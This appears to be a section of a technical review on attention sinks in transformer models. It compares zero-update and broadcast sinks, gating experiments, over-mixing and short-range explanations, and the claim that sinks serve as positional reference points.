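Two measurements distinguish these computations in larger models. The value-norm ratio divides the length of the dominant token's value vector by the typical length of the others. The stable rank describes how similar the head's updates to different tokens are. If U is the matrix of these updates, with one row per token and singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, then

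stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

The stable rank equals 1 if every row of the matrix is a multiple of the same vector. Singular values of 10, 2 and 1 give a stable rank of 1.05, and three equal singular values give 3. A broadcast sink should have a value-norm ratio and a stable rank both near 1, because almost everything the head adds is a multiple of v_sink. A zero-update sink has a value-norm ratio close to zero.

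Fesser and colleagues applied both measurements to every sink they detected in DINOv2-G, the largest of Meta's DINOv2 vision transformers, and found two clusters. In the early and middle layers, most sinks had value vectors less than 0.2 times the usual length. In deeper layers, a second group had value vectors of ordinary length and a stable rank of about 1. One of OpenAI's CLIP models, which match images with text, also had both kinds of sink.

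Adding registers does not remove either kind of sink. In a version of DINOv2-G with four registers, the registers took over most of the attention that had gone to dominant patches and the summary token. Most of the resulting sinks had short value vectors, and a smaller group were broadcast sinks.

Interventions on trained vision models supported the distinction. For zero-update sinks, setting the sink's value vector to zero or replacing it with a sink's value vector from another image barely changed the final patch vectors. Inserting an ordinary value vector, or blocking attention to the sink, changed them much more. For broadcast sinks, zeroing the value vector or blocking attention had a large effect.

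However, replacing a broadcast sink's value vector with the head's average sink value, or with one from another image, had a much smaller effect than inserting an ordinary value vector. In the tested heads, then, the broadcast was mostly the same for every image, more like a fixed bias than the changing message in the toy task. This fits the earlier finding that vision models with registers work almost as well when every register is replaced by its average over many images.

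### What gates do to each kind

A gate lets a head output zero directly, but it gives the head no new way to add the same vector to every token. Fesser and colleagues therefore compared gates with a "global pathway", which computes a weighted average of all tokens and adds it to each one through a learned gate. They also used a penalty to discourage attention from adding a shared vector itself.

They trained four vision transformers, each with 24 layers of 16 heads, for 50 epochs. They counted a sink whenever at least 90% of queries gave the same token at least half their attention. They classed a sink as zero-update if its value-norm ratio was at most 0.2 and as broadcast if the ratio was at least 0.5. The last column is a segmentation score on the Pascal VOC images, where higher is better.

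| Version | Zero-update sinks per image | Broadcast sinks per image | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2 | 0.601 |
| Gated | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0 | 0.595 |
| Global pathway with penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 54.9 | 0.527 |
| Gated, with pathway and penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6 | 0.610 |

The gate eliminated the zero-update sinks and made broadcast sinks about 40 times more common. The model with the fewest sinks had the worst scores, so removing sinks is not a good goal in itself.

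The increase in broadcast sinks is better established than the decrease in zero-update sinks. Under a stricter rule, which requires every query to give the token at least half its attention, broadcast sinks still rose from 0.02 to 1.56 per image. But under that rule the standard model had only 0.02 zero-update sinks per image, too few for a meaningful decrease. Each version was trained only once, and sinks were rare in all of them, since 3.80 sinks per image is about 1% of the 368 heads counted.

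The count may also misclassify sinks in gated models, because it uses the length of the value vector, while the gate acts later, on the head's output. A gated head can attend to a token with a long value vector and then close its gate, so some of the 3.80 "broadcast" sinks may add very little. The drop to 0.53 does not rule this out, because the penalty acted on the attention output before the gate and so discouraged these sinks whether or not the gate suppressed them. Measuring what the heads add after the gate would show how much these sinks contribute.

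### How far this carries over to language models

Under a causal mask, the first token of a text can attend only to itself, so it cannot collect or pass on information about the text that follows. If that token is always the same beginning-of-text marker, its value vector is the same in every text, and it can add only a constant. In a vision transformer, any patch can gather information from the whole image. A full stop in the middle of a text is an intermediate case, since it can gather information from everything before it.

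Most evidence on first-token sinks in language models fits the zero-update account. The first token's value vectors are short, and two Qwen models worked without them in high-sink heads. Heads that give the first token less weight may use it as a constant broadcast, which would explain why zeroing its value vector in every head damaged Qwen3-8B.

Even a short value vector can affect a head's output through its direction. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that sink value vectors consistently point against those of other tokens, and concludes that sinks actively suppress information. When the researchers set the sink's value vector to zero, the outputs of heads with small updates moved towards the other tokens' shared direction.

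The output formula shows how this could help. Suppose the sink has 90% of the weight, ō has length 1, and v_sink has length 0.1 and points the opposite way. The other tokens contribute 0.10 and the sink −0.09, which leaves 0.01. The scale factor reduces the unwanted output tenfold, and the opposing value vector reduces it tenfold again. The opposing vector therefore refines the zero update rather than replacing it. It can cancel only a component that ō has in most texts, and the Qwen results suggest that high-sink heads can work without it.

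Sinks at later tokens are better candidates for carrying content. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks*, describe a mechanism they call "catch, tag, release". In a head with two sinks, they found that the outputs formed groups according to which sink each token attended to, and that the same groups appeared in the residual stream in deeper layers. The sinks had in effect labelled the tokens, which a single zero-update sink cannot do. The labels persist, but the grouping does not show that later layers use them. Zhang and colleagues present the mechanism as an addition to earlier accounts and apply it to sinks whose position depends on the text.

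*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) studies models that combine text with sound and video, and describes the sink's contribution as a shared bias added to all tokens. Injecting extra information into the sink tokens consistently improved results. The sinks can therefore transmit information in these models, though the test does not show how much they normally transmit.

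Diffusion language models refine a whole text over several steps and have no causal mask. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), their sinks often move between steps, while those in ordinary language models mostly stay in place. The fixed first-token sink therefore seems to depend on the causal mask rather than on language itself, so the vision results may not hold for causal models.

The effect of gates may not carry over either. In the 7-billion-parameter language models of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the best gates removed about 90% of sinks. That count included dominant tokens with value vectors of any length, so the gates did not produce enough broadcast sinks to offset the loss of zero-update sinks. Some of the remaining sinks could still be broadcast sinks, and measuring their value vectors would show this.

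### Limiting how much tokens mix

Barbero and colleagues explain sinks by their function in the network as a whole. They argue that a sink takes attention away from the other tokens and so prevents "over-mixing", which includes the oversmoothing described earlier and gets worse with longer texts as well as with depth.

They measure mixing by how strongly token j's final vector depends on a small change in token i's initial vector. For a model with L layers, they prove that this sensitivity is at most

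C^L × Σ over paths from i to j of (ā₁ × ā₂ × … × ā_L)

A path chooses one token per layer, and C limits how much any layer can amplify a change. Each ā is the attention weight between two consecutive tokens on the path, summed over heads, plus an extra term when the path stays at the same token. If sinks reduce the weights between ordinary tokens to a tenth of their value, a path with two moves between ordinary tokens contributes a hundredth as much. The derivation treats the attention weights as fixed and gives only an upper limit, so it shows how sinks could reduce mixing but not how much mixing a model can tolerate.

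The bound suggests that larger models and those trained on longer contexts should have more sinks. The share of strong first-token sinks rises with size in Llama 3.1, though these models differ in width and training as well as depth. To test the effect of context length, Barbero and colleagues trained models with about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each. Models trained on sequences of 128 tokens had almost no sinks. Sinks became much more common with longer sequences before levelling off, while the models' losses stayed similar.

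They also gave Gemma 7B addition problems of increasing length. The final token vectors stayed further from their average with the beginning-of-text marker than without it, and this gap grew with prompt length. This fits the earlier test in which a one-word change spread further without the marker.

The over-mixing account mostly describes what the scaling achieves, since a lower factor 1 − A_sink means less mixing. Barbero and colleagues themselves describe sinks as a way to build approximate no-ops. Their account differs from the zero-update account on why a head should be off. In the zero-update account, the head has nothing useful to add for that query. In the over-mixing account, the model may need to turn heads off even when each could add something useful, because their combined effect would be harmful.

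The sink's short value vector favours the zero-update account, because a head that should add nothing needs a short one. Fesser and colleagues prove that adding exactly the same vector to every token leaves the differences between tokens unchanged. A sink with a long value vector could therefore also keep tokens distinct, although a very long shared vector would shrink their differences after normalisation.

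A more direct test would set the scale factor to 1 in a single head, then in many heads at once. If changing each head alone causes nearly its full share of the damage, the problem is that head's unwanted output. If the damage appears mainly when many layers change together, accumulated mixing matters more.

### Favouring nearby text

Sun, Canziani and colleagues observed that heads with sinks mostly attend to tokens close to the query, which fits their view of sinks as a way to ignore distant text.

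A dominant token cannot make a head prefer nearby text, because it shrinks the weights of near and distant tokens by the same factor. Suppose one nearby token has a logit of 4 and 1,000 distant tokens each have a logit of −2. The nearby token gets 29% of the weight and the distant ones 71%. Adding a dominant token with a logit of 7 reduces these shares to 4% and 11%, which is the same ratio apart from rounding. The preference for nearby text must come from the keys, queries and position encoding. The dominant token can only reduce the head's output when nothing nearby matches, which is a special case of the scaling account.

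The main evidence is the context-length ablation, in which sinks became rare once the training loss left out early positions. In the most extreme case, the loss covered only positions 2,048 to 4,096, and the sink ratio was 1.2%. Extending the range beyond the first 256 positions made little difference.

Barbero and colleagues found more sinks with longer training contexts, which appears to contradict this result. However, they found almost no sinks at 128 tokens, and the shortest range in the 7-billion-parameter models was 256. The need for sinks may level off at a few hundred tokens, or at a shorter length in larger models.

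The models trained without early losses are a better test. Mixing should be greatest at late positions, so the over-mixing account predicts many sinks there in these models, while the short-range account predicts few. The published ratios do not distinguish between the two accounts, because they come from early positions without training loss, where the zero-update account also predicts few sinks. The obvious next step is to measure the same models on sequences of 4,096 tokens, at the positions they were trained on.

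Dominant tokens probably do more than help heads ignore distant text. Heads in sliding-window layers cannot attend to distant tokens, but the gains from sink logits in MiMo-V2-Flash suggest that these heads still benefit from being able to add nothing.

### A reference point for positions

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025), in *What are you sinking?*, argue that dominant tokens act as the origin of a coordinate system, which lets other tokens establish their relative positions. They distinguish three patterns:

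- In Llama, Mistral and Gemma, a single token at the start receives 30% to 40% of the attention.
- In Qwen 2.5 and Phi-2, several tokens, such as commas, receive 10% to 15% each.
- In BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, which read in both directions, attention shifts from the start token in early layers to the end token in later ones.

Ruscio and colleagues attribute these patterns to position encoding. When a model rotates queries and keys according to position, those of the first token are not rotated because it is at position 0, which they say gives it a computational advantage.

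This argument has a mathematical problem. If R_i is the rotation at position i, the score depends only on the distance between the two tokens:

(R_i q)·(R_j k) = q·(R_(j−i) k)

Numbering the positions from 1,000 instead of 0 would rotate the first token by a large angle but leave every score unchanged. The first token's lack of rotation at position 0 therefore cannot give it an advantage. Gu and colleagues also found sinks in a model with no position encoding.

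*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) tested the explanation in five trained models. When the text was a single token repeated, no head had a first-token sink. Inserting one different token raised the share of heads with such a sink to 68–80% in Llama 2 7B and 42–55% in Qwen2-7B, but the share stayed near zero in Pythia-1B. The position encoding was the same in both cases, so it cannot produce the sinks by itself.

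The evidence for the three patterns is mostly correlational. Ruscio and colleagues treated attention maps as networks and measured how connected and centralised they were, using sentences of 6 to 50 tokens. The measurements differ between models, but they counted an average of 1.00 reference tokens in Llama 3.2 3B and only 1.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The models also differ in training data and tokenisation, so position encoding is only one possible reason for the differences.

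A weaker version of the account is compatible with scaling. The dominant token's logit, s, is nearly constant, and the head compares all the other logits with it, as in the factor σ(LSE − s). In that sense, s is a reference point for how well the context matches a query, though not for where tokens are.

The stronger claim, that models need such a token to represent positions, competes with the scaling account. Gated models have few sinks, yet they matched or slightly exceeded standard models on the long-context test RULER at lengths up to 32,000 tokens. A more specific test would use tasks that depend on exact position, such as copying the token 50 places back. Gated models should do worse on these tasks than standard models with similar overall loss if models need dominant tokens to represent positions, but not if the tokens only scale the heads' outputs.
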